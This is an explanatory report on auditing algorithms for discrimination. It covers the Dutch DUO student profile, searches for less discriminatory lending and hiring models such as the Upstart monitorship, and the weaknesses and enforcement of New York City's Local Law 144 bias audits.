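Totals can work well for a simple rule. The profile used only three characteristics, so students who shared all three should have received the same score. An analyst can therefore count how many students of each origin had high-scoring combinations of characteristics. This would not work for a model with hundreds of inputs, because students who shared those three characteristics could still get very different scores.

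According to Erasmus Magazine, the totals also showed that even among students with low risk scores, those of non-European descent received more visits than others. Some of the disparity must therefore have arisen after the scoring, perhaps when staff chose whom to visit.

In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination caused by a profile used to score students, and announced €61 million in compensation. The profile had been in use for over ten years and had scored more than 350,000 students.

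#### Could software have found the problem without the totals?

Holstege and colleagues re-examined the case with an open-source tool that looks for groups of people whom a system treats differently, without using any protected trait. The tool starts with everyone in a single cluster, then repeatedly splits the cluster in which the chosen measure varies most. Here, the measure was whether the profile rated a student as high risk. The tool forms the clusters from 80% of the data and tests the differences on the other 20%, with a correction for multiple tests.

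For 2014, the tool divided 214,599 students into three clusters, after students whose distance from their parents was unknown had been left out. The researchers then used the official totals to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at university, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
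| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

If students in the same cluster were equally likely to be rated high risk whatever their origin, these figures imply that the profile rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of other students. Like the weighted estimates above, this calculation probably understates the gap.

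The result is encouraging but partly circular. The tool formed its clusters from the same three characteristics that DUO used in its scores, so it was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents scored highly. On their own, the clusters describe the profile DUO designed. Showing ethnic disparity required the last column, which came from the statistics office.

Clustering can also miss a disadvantaged group whose members are spread evenly across the clusters. Holstege and colleagues accept that their tool cannot establish discrimination and present it as a starting point for experts. It may be most useful for helping an organisation decide what data to request. In the DUO case, a compliance officer who saw the third cluster in 2014 could have asked Statistics Netherlands who was in it.

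### What should the software do with trait data?

A fairness tool should store protected traits separately from the decision records and link the two only by code. The people who build or run the decision system should not have access to the stored traits. The analyst should be able to request rates and ratios but not individual records, and the tool should log each request.

Before running any analysis, the tool should require the user to enter the legal basis for using the data and explain why less sensitive data would not work. For an AI system in the EU, the basis might be Article 4a. An American credit card lender might enter a self-test, or state that it has only estimates of protected traits. The tool should block requests to collect data that the user cannot legally hold.

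For every result, the report should also state where the group labels came from. If people supplied them, the report should give the response rate for each outcome. If the software inferred them, the report should name the method, give a range for the disparity and show the results under alternative methods. The first lender in the BISG example would have passed on a single impact ratio of 0.87, but a range would have shown that the true ratio could be below 0.8.

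The tool should set a deletion date when it imports the data, and bring the date forward if the organisation corrects the bias sooner. Deletion has to cover backups, exported files and analysts' own copies. If a dispute has begun, the tool should alert a lawyer before it deletes anything, because the organisation may need another legal basis to keep the data as evidence.

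## Can software show that a disparity is justified or avoidable?

The impact ratio of 0.75 in the worked example could come from a system that finds good employees in the only practical way, or from one that tests for something the job does not require. To tell which, a court needs to know what the system is for, how well it serves that purpose, and whether another system would serve it with less harm.

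### Does the system serve its purpose?

The stated purpose matters because a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. Upstart, an American lending platform, predicts whether borrowers will default and whether they will repay early, according to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by Relman Colfax, the law firm that monitored the company. Early repayment costs investors interest, even though the borrower has paid in full. Software can measure how well the model predicts early repayment, but it is a legal question whether a lender may treat applicants worse because they are likely to repay early.

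The Uniform Guidelines allow three ways to validate a hiring test. Criterion-related validation compares people's scores with a measure of how well they do the job, such as sales. Content validation relies on the test's resemblance to the work, as with a typing test for a typist. Construct validation relies on the test measuring an underlying characteristic that the job needs, such as spatial ability. Under the guidelines, an employer cannot rely mainly on content validation for a test of traits such as intelligence or personality. An employer that used games like pymetrics' to measure altruism would therefore need criterion-related or construct validation.

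A fairness tool can do the arithmetic for a criterion-related study. Suppose an employer compares the scores of 200 recruits with their output a year later and finds a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If scores and output were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this strong in fewer than one in a thousand studies. But the scores account for only about 6% of the variation in output (0.25 squared). Whether that justifies the disparity depends on the job and the jurisdiction. Under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, much weaker evidence would be enough.

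Such a study is only as good as its measure of performance. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill had compared workers' test scores with supervisors' rankings of them. The U.S. Supreme Court objected that there was no way to know what criteria the supervisors had used. The workers studied were also experienced, white and mostly in senior jobs, although the mill used the tests on new applicants. A fairness tool would have accepted the same rankings as its outcome column and reported a correlation.

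Software can do less to answer the European question of proportionality. It can show how many people a practice disadvantages and what the organisation gains, but no formula can determine how much stigma a lower fraud rate justifies.

### Why accuracy rarely points to one model

An employer or lender that has validated its system may still have picked a needlessly harmful version of it. Many models make the same number of mistakes but about different people, which researchers call "model multiplicity". For example, a hiring model that relies on unbroken employment and one that relies on work samples might be equally accurate, but the second would probably reject fewer women who have taken career breaks.

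A tool can train many versions of a model, with different inputs or settings, and plot each one's accuracy against its impact ratio. Vendors already sell such searches. Zest AI's *Automating the Search for the Fairest Model* describes one for lenders and claims that it reduces disparities "with little to no impact on accuracy", though Zest AI has a commercial interest in that claim.

Suppose a lender runs a search of this kind and tests two models on 10,000 past applicants whose outcomes it knows.

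| | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Group A approved | 3,600 of 6,000 (60%) | 3,600 of 6,000 (60%) |
| Group B approved | 1,800 of 4,000 (45%) | 2,016 of 4,000 (50.4%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 | 2,030 |

The alternative meets the four-fifths threshold and makes only 30 more mistakes in 10,000 decisions. But if the models disagree only about the 216 extra people whom the alternative approves, 123 of those people must default and only 93 repay to produce that difference.

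*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) mentions a rule of thumb that a lender needs three good accounts to break even on one defaulter. By that rule, the 123 defaults would cancel the profit on 369 good loans, while the alternative would add only 93. The defaults would also harm the borrowers. But 93 people whom the original model refused would get loans they could repay.

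Accuracy doesn't show these effects because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Another model with an accuracy of 0.797 and an impact ratio of 0.84 could be more profitable than the original if it approved fewer people who default and its extra mistakes were rejections of good borrowers. A tool should therefore let the user assign a cost to each kind of mistake and plot the resulting total too.

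### How to search every linear model

Training a few hundred variants can show that a better model exists, but not that none does. Gillis and colleagues designed a method that can do either for linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and approves everyone whose total reaches a fixed level. The method has five steps:

1. Take records of applicants that the lender did not use to train its current model, including each person's group and whether they repaid.
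2. Measure the current model's error rates on these records. The false negative rate is the share of good borrowers it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves.
3. Choose a measure of disparity, such as the gap between groups in false negative rates or in approval rates.
4. Set a tolerance for each error rate. The default is zero, so an alternative may not do worse on either.
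5. Have a solver find the weights that give the smallest disparity within those limits.

In symbols, the solver looks for the model *f* that solves this problem:

minimise disparity(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂

FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, the subscript 0 marks the current model's rates, and the two ε terms are the tolerances. If both tolerances were zero, the method would reject the alternative in the loan example because that alternative approves more people who default.

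Most fairness algorithms replace the count of mistakes with a smoother quantity that is easier to optimise, so they can miss a better model. This solver counts mistakes exactly, using a variable for each applicant that is 1 if the model misclassifies them and 0 if not. It divides the possible weights into regions and discards any region that cannot contain a better model than the best found so far. It also tracks the lowest disparity that any remaining model could have. The search is complete when that figure equals the disparity of the best model found.

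Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three public datasets, using two kinds of starting model. In all 18, they found a linear model with a smaller gap in false negative rates than the starting model's, and in 14 the solver proved within an hour that no linear model could do better. In one audit of home-equity credit records, the gap between people with thin credit files and everyone else fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3.

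The results were weaker on applicants the search had not used. The gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18 audits, but in 16 at least one of the alternative's error rates was higher than the starting model's. Many of these differences were small. In one audit of German credit records, however, the share of defaulters approved rose from 34% to 62%, a costly increase that a lender relying on the search alone would not have expected. That dataset has only 1,000 people, and the search used a fifth of them.

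A failed search also does not prove that a disparity is unavoidable, because it covers only linear models with the inputs and records supplied. A different kind of model or an additional input might succeed. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across families of models as well as within one, using mortgage lending as its example.

### Should companies have a duty to search?

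A rejected applicant can rarely search for a less discriminatory model because she has neither the company's model nor its data. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that the company should do the search. They think that when a system has a disparate impact, an equally accurate and less discriminatory one almost always exists. They want courts to treat a reasonable search before using a model as part of the company's burden of justification. They also want new laws on algorithms to require companies to search for less discriminatory models and adopt them.

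The article's legal argument depends on the word "necessity". *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version, argues that a model is hardly necessary if reasonable effort would have found a fairer one that works as well. But Title VII makes the claimant prove that an alternative exists. The argument fits EU law better, because the burden there is already on the respondent.

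*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes how American lenders test for discrimination, using accounts from 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Every lender represented had a team for this work, and many participants said their firms looked for alternatives when a model failed a disparity test. Their main reason was fear of an unpleasant examination by a regulator, more than fear of lawsuits.

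Most of the searches were basic, and firms usually just removed one input, retrained the model and checked whether the disparity shrank. One engineer called this an "old school method" that no longer works. Only a few firms trained thousands of candidate models. Firms also commonly aimed to produce a file that would satisfy the examiner. A duty to search could therefore generate a lot of paperwork and few better models unless someone checks the quality of the search. Even the incentive to satisfy examiners has weakened, because the CFPB stopped pursuing bias cases based only on statistics and then removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

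#### What a search cannot establish

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that good results on existing data are not enough to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. For example, a rule could approve everyone who repaid in the lender's old records, plus everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no disparity among the new applicants, but it would ruin the lender by approving every new applicant, whether or not they could repay.

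No court would accept that rule, but a flexible model can do something similar less obviously by memorising the data. Developers guard against this by testing models on records they have held back. By the time of a trial, both sides have seen all the records, so none are left for a fair test. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to judge whether an alternative would reasonably be expected to work in future, and should be more suspicious of one that is much more complicated than the original.

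They also identify a mathematical limit on how far a company can reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. The worked example shows why a company can often reduce a disparity substantially within this limit. Half of group A and 37.5% of group B are qualified, so a system that made no mistakes would have an impact ratio of 0.75, and any higher ratio requires mistakes. But the employer could reach a ratio of 1 with as few as 50 mistakes, by recommending 50 unqualified people from group B, while the existing system makes 180 mistakes.

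Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the best model is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently as the data grows. They do not think this should stop companies from searching, because a company can find a better model without finding the best one. In some of their tests on real data, randomly generated alternative models reduced disparity among new people without worsening performance.

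These limits suggest that the law can workably require a company to make a reasonable search, but not to find the least discriminatory model. The standard of proof will also matter. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test that assumes no alternative exists and rejects that assumption only if the data are inconsistent with it. With a small sample, such a test will often favour the company because there is too little evidence to reject the assumption.

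### Who decides how much accuracy to give up?

At most lenders, the business side decides whether to adopt an alternative model that reduces a disparity. Participants in the interviews by Black and colleagues said that compliance teams could recommend an alternative, but executives could reject it and accept the legal risk. Some firms would accept a 1% or 2% loss in a model's performance to reduce a disparity, while others would accept no loss. One participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard performance score was meaningful.

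Some participants thought this was inconsistent, because a lender might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse a much smaller loss that would reduce a disparity. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three tolerances that recur in practice: one or two percentage points, the original model's margin of error, or anything better than the lender's previous model. The alternative in the loan example would meet the first, since its accuracy is only 0.3 points lower.

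The legal wording is compatible with all of these positions. Relman Colfax found phrases ranging from "equally effective" to "substantially equally valid", but found no agency or court that had defined any of them numerically.

#### The dispute between Upstart and its monitor

Relman Colfax was writing from experience, as its work with Upstart had ended in deadlock over this question. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, had complained that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage borrowers of colour. In December 2020 the groups and Upstart appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm found no evidence that any single input acted as a proxy for race, but the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, its threshold for seeking alternatives.

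The monitor trained many versions of the model and concentrated on two of them.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Investors' expected profit | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

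The profit figures assume that Upstart's own predictions were exactly right, which the monitor doubted because the model appeared to predict too many defaults.

To decide how much error was acceptable, the monitor measured how much the performance of Upstart's model varied across different parts of the data. It estimated a 68% chance that the average error would fall within 10 points of the reported figure. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it adopted its model, so the monitor thought a court might well find that any alternative within the range, which included Model 2 but not Model 4, served the business equally well.

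Upstart instead tested both models on the same parts of the data and looked at the difference between them. The two methods can lead to different conclusions. In the loan example, the original model's accuracy of 0.800 has a standard error of 0.004, so the alternative's 0.797 falls within the kind of range the monitor used. But the models give different predictions for 216 people, and the original is right about 123 of them. A split that uneven would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time, so the alternative is statistically significantly worse on Upstart's kind of test.

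Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, because some parts of the data are harder for any model to predict and a direct comparison removes that variation. But it does not show whether the difference in accuracy matters. The monitor's range does not quite show this either, because it narrows as the amount of data grows. With a million past applicants instead of 10,000, the standard error in the example would be 0.0004, and the same alternative would fall outside the range although its cost per loan had not changed.

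The monitor's better evidence came from comparing models on loans from two periods. An alternative trained on loans from before December 2018 was 8.9 points worse than a comparable baseline on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. A performance gap that nearly disappears within months is a poor reason to keep a disparity. However, the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to remove, which may have made the alternative look better than it was.

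Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the parties argued about the method for future models and never agreed. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search whenever the ratio falls below 0.90. The company argued that its business depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. It offered its own method for finding alternatives, but the monitor did not validate it.

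Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because it has already tuned the original to do as well as possible on its chosen measure. That seems right, and it makes Upstart's position hard to reconcile with a serious search. But Relman Colfax also conceded that a court might agree with Upstart. A lender would have a stronger case if it decided before the search how much performance it would give up for fairness, and set that limit at the loss it already accepts as its models age.

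### When is the correction itself unlawful?

An organisation that finds a better model must still be careful about how and when it switches. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven had thrown out its firefighters' promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates had passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates, low enough for a prima facie case.

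The written exam counted for 60% of the mark and the oral exam for 40%. New Haven pointed to evidence that a 30/70 weighting would have put some Black candidates in line for promotion. This was in effect an alternative model with the same two inputs and different weights. The U.S. Supreme Court said nobody had shown that this weighting was an equally valid way to choose officers, and that switching to it after the exam could have broken the ban on altering test results by race. Yet the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. New Haven might therefore have been free to choose the 30/70 weighting before anyone took the exam.

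#### Choosing a model or deciding about a person

Corrections use protected traits at different points, and the legal risk generally rises as the trait gets closer to the individual decision.

| Correction | Where the trait is used | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Compare finished models by impact ratio before use | In choosing the model | The easiest to defend, though US opponents may allege a racial purpose |
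| Train a model to reduce a gap between groups | In setting the model's weights | Disputed in the United States, even if the finished model does not use the trait |
| Give each group its own cut-off | In each person's decision | Banned for US employment tests; likely to be disparate treatment or direct discrimination elsewhere |

The case for the first method is that the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone, and an applicant's race never changes her score. Under disparate-impact law, courts are also supposed to compare the effects of alternatives on each group, which requires group data. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the firm's lawyers approved this kind of search because it kept race at "arm's length".

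The objection is that a company may choose a model because of its racial results. In hiring, where places are limited, each extra person selected from one group displaces someone else, who could claim that race was the reason. The Justice Department raises a similar objection to race-neutral changes made to alter the racial balance. Repeated comparisons also make choosing a model harder to distinguish from training one. One lender lets its modellers estimate bias but limits how often they can do so, because someone who ran the estimate 150 times could in effect build a model around race.

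The objection is stronger when a company rejects a clearly better model to reach a target ratio than when it picks the fairer of two models that perform about equally. In the second case, an applicant who loses out has no strong claim to the place, because an equally good model would not have selected her. American courts have not yet settled where the boundary lies.

Many lenders fear crossing the legal line, so they do not let model builders see protected traits or even the results of disparity tests. An engineer described colleagues who knew only that they had to change a model and had to guess how. The same fear leads many firms to avoid newer methods that use group data in training, although most participants thought complex models need these methods.

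#### Positive action in the EU

EU law permits some measures that favour a disadvantaged group, but it restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because an individual man's circumstances could still decide the choice in his favour. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex.

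A lower cut-off for women looks much like the Swedish rule, because it automatically prefers some women to men with higher scores. An employer might argue for a tie-break between people whose scores are too close to distinguish. But after *Marschall*, someone would have to consider each candidate individually, which defeats the purpose of an automatic correction. Choosing a fairer model that ignores sex gives no candidate a preference for being a woman, so the employer can present it as removing an unnecessary disadvantage. Article 4a of the AI Act may allow the employer to use sensitive data, on a trait such as ethnicity, to search for a fairer model.

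### What should the tool record and when should it warn?

Before a search for alternatives begins, the tool should make the user enter the system's purpose, the measure of performance, how serious each kind of mistake is and the largest loss of performance the organisation will accept. It should then lock these entries. If an executive later rejects an alternative within that limit, the log should show who rejected it and why.

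The tool should record every model it trains, including the failures, and hold back some data for a single test of the shortlisted models. It should check that an alternative does not help one group by creating a new disparity for another, which was one of Relman Colfax's conditions. If the search finds no alternative, the report should list the kinds of model, inputs and tolerances searched rather than state that no alternative exists.

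For any proposed correction, the tool should check whether the corrected system would use a person's protected trait to make a decision. If so, the tool should warn the user and require a lawyer's approval, except in American hiring, where it should already have disabled such corrections. It should give a similar warning if the user tries to apply a new model to people who have already received their results, even if that model does not use the trait.

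## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test so far of a law that prescribes a fairness calculation. Since July 2023, employers in the city that rely on certain automated hiring tools have had to get an annual bias audit and publish a summary of the results. Few employers have published a summary, and the published results do not reliably show whether a tool discriminates.

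### Who is covered, and what must they publish?

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its implementing rule bar employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must have no stake in the employer or vendor, but needs no licence or particular qualification.

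The law applies only if two conditions are met. First, the software must use a method in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and how much each one counts. A formula that a person wrote entirely by hand is exempt, even if it discriminates. Second, the employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each needs an audit. One that gives the score and a single interview 50% each probably does not, although the score counts for more.

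The audit covers two sex categories, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of the two, which makes 23 impact ratios. The employer must post these on its website with the number of applicants in each category, their selection or scoring rates, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

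The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer could owe at most about $547,500 for a year, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

### The two calculations

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the impact ratio as in the worked example, so that employer would publish 1.00 for group A and 0.75 for group B. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first calculates a scoring rate:

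scoring rate = people in the group who score above the whole sample's median ÷ everyone in the group

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the highest group's scoring rate

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a job, the tool scores all 200, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 20, so interviewed | 15 | 5 |
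| Above the median but not interviewed | 35 | 45 |
| At or below the median | 50 | 50 |

Half of each group scores above the median, so the employer publishes an impact ratio of 1.00. But the employer interviews 15% of group A and 5% of group B, a ratio of 0.33, and the gap is statistically significant (*z* is 2.4). The published figure would be correct under the rule, but a reader could not detect the gap in interview rates from it.

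The median can also raise a false alarm. If 60 people from group A and 40 from group B scored above it, the published ratio would be 0.67, even if the employer rejected only the 20 lowest scorers, ten from each group. Tied scores can also be a problem, because the rule counts only people above the median. If more than half of the applicants get the top score, that score is the median and nobody is above it, so the ratio is zero divided by zero.

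Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores. Software can do this by plotting the impact ratio at every possible cut-off and marking the one the employer uses. The law would still require the employer to publish the ratio at the median score.

#### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, although applicants could still sue under discrimination law. The audit also doesn't have to test whether the scores predict job performance, so a tool that picked applicants at random should do well.

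The audit also does not have to cover age or disability, so an audit that meets New York's requirements might contain no evidence for an age claim like Derek Mobley's against Workday.

The choice of data is also fairly open. An employer with enough records of its own cannot use test data, but it can use records pooled from several employers if its own are included. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor can leave out particular periods if the published summary discloses this.

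### How many employers published an audit?

To find out what a job seeker could learn, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices. The students covered a random sample of 391 employers, mainly ones that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its profiles on two job sites.

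| | Employers | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent by email. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and employers of warehouse or shop staff may behave differently.

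The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has complied. They asked employers to explain, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

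Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some other employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because nobody has to audit the human decisions that replace the software.

#### Did employers publish only good results?

Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports, which contained 386 impact ratios. Nine of those ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. The researchers suspect that employers withheld unfavourable audits. Several auditors had told them about clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began.

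Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits they collected. Much of the difference from the figure above comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If 2.3% of all ratios were low, and these were scattered at random, about 41% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

The larger collection shows that many employers and vendors published results that a claimant's lawyer could use. Selective publication probably kept some bad results out of the collection, but not all of them.

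### What went into the audits

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The arithmetic was easy, but the data was hard to get. The law places its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records, and some refused to release them or relied on non-disclosure agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data for the audit.

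Many clients had not recorded applicants' race or sex. Auditors said that some people in the industry guessed these from names, although the city does not allow it. One client with no data on gender assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of the American population is. An impact ratio based on that assumption does not measure how the hiring tool treated the women and men who applied.

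An auditor also told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some practitioners thought that advising a client on how to reduce bias was part of an independent auditor's job, while others thought it would compromise the auditor's independence. In a few early audits, the employer used another of its own departments and decided that this was independent enough.

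The interviews also gave some evidence in the law's favour. Auditors said the law had led clients to document their systems and discuss bias for the first time. One compared it to a first pancake, which comes out badly but improves the next ones. These are the opinions of people who sell audits, and Groves and colleagues found no evidence that applicants' outcomes had much influence on the auditors' work.

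The published audits have similar weaknesses. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of reports used test data. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which gives no information about the tool. The law requires employers to publish the date they first used the tool, but the researchers could not find it for 86% of audits. In 62% they could not tell which job the tool was for, although the law does not require employers to disclose this.

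#### How much could missing answers matter?

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The ratios leave these applicants out, so Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much including them could change each result.

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to group B and 45% of the most successful group, so the published ratio is 0.89. Another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.59. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%, and the ratio would be 1.33.

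Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. They concede that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed, more realistically, that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, they found that 28% of the ratios could still be below the threshold.

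### How did the city enforce the law?

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited mostly for complaints and received few. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first".

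Applicants had little reason to complain about tools they did not know about, and complaining was also difficult. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

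The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The department had taken the companies' names from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review could not have found an employer that had published no audit.

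Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential problems the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. Even by their account, the department refused the changes most likely to uncover employers that publish nothing.

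#### What has changed in 2026?

In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described the same three duties as before: an annual audit, a published summary and a notice. It warned that compliance could tighten quickly if the department carried out the comptroller's recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, but the study does not change what an audit must contain. Connecticut's new law, partly modelled on New York's, will require notices from October 2027 but not bias audits.

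### Was the problem the scope or the metric?

Wright and colleagues blame the shortage of audits mainly on employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them. Many of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed, and some said that lobbying by vendors and large employers had narrowed the definition. Nearly all the employers that replied said they were exempt, which supports this explanation. But only 26 replied, and an employer that was ignoring the law would have had little reason to admit it.

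Weak enforcement would also explain why employers did not publish audit results. An employer that knew it was covered could publish nothing and face little risk of a fine, whereas publishing a low ratio could help an applicant to sue. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to inspect the hiring processes of employers that published nothing, and they have no power to do so.

The narrow metric helps to explain why the audits that appeared are so uninformative. An auditor can follow the rule exactly and still use a cut-off that the employer does not use, or merge jobs whose disparities cancel out, as in the pymetrics data. The metric cannot explain why so few audits appeared, because a short calculation is cheaper than a thorough one.

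Fixing only the definition or only the metric would have achieved little. A wider definition would have produced more audits with the same defects. A more revealing metric would have improved only a few dozen reports, and might even have reduced their number, since employers with results they wanted to hide would have had a stronger reason to call themselves exempt. The city needed to settle who was covered, and check, before a better metric could do much good.

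### What could better software have changed?

The audit firm Eticas.ai has automated the required calculations in a product called ITACA_144. The firm's founder and its lead data scientist, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, say in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) that it costs a fraction of a manual audit, but they give no prices or test results. The firm also sells a fuller product that performs many of the extra checks they want the law to require, so it would gain business if their recommendations were adopted.

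Their main concern about data is that clients can submit almost any records they choose. The racial make-up of applicants in some published audits made them doubt that the records came from New York. They recommend using only records from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city. This would make audits easier to compare but shrink the samples, so more small employers would have to rely on pooled or test data.

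They also want to abolish the provision that lets an auditor omit the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino are right that the provision makes these groups less visible. But the employer must still publish each omitted category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, so anyone can calculate the missing ratio from a complete report. It would be better to print every ratio and add a warning where the numbers are small, which software can do automatically.

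Their most useful proposal is for the regulator to pick a small share of audited systems at random and run each one with its developers and auditors present. An auditor usually has to trust the data that the client supplies, and these checks could expose an employer that had left out inconvenient records. The proposal would cost the city money and require expertise that Mayuga said her department lacked.

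Software could have prevented many of the errors in the published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. The usual cause was disagreement about which groups could serve as the comparator, so a tool should flag any ratio above 1 and require the auditor to explain it. A tool could also require the date of first use before producing a report, show the range of impact ratios possible given the missing answers, and store the query that selected the records so that a second auditor could see which ones the first had left out.

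To help determine whether the law applies, a tool could record how much weight the employer says it gives each criterion, along with a date and a name. The employer could still give a convenient answer, but a regulator could later compare it with what recruiters actually did.

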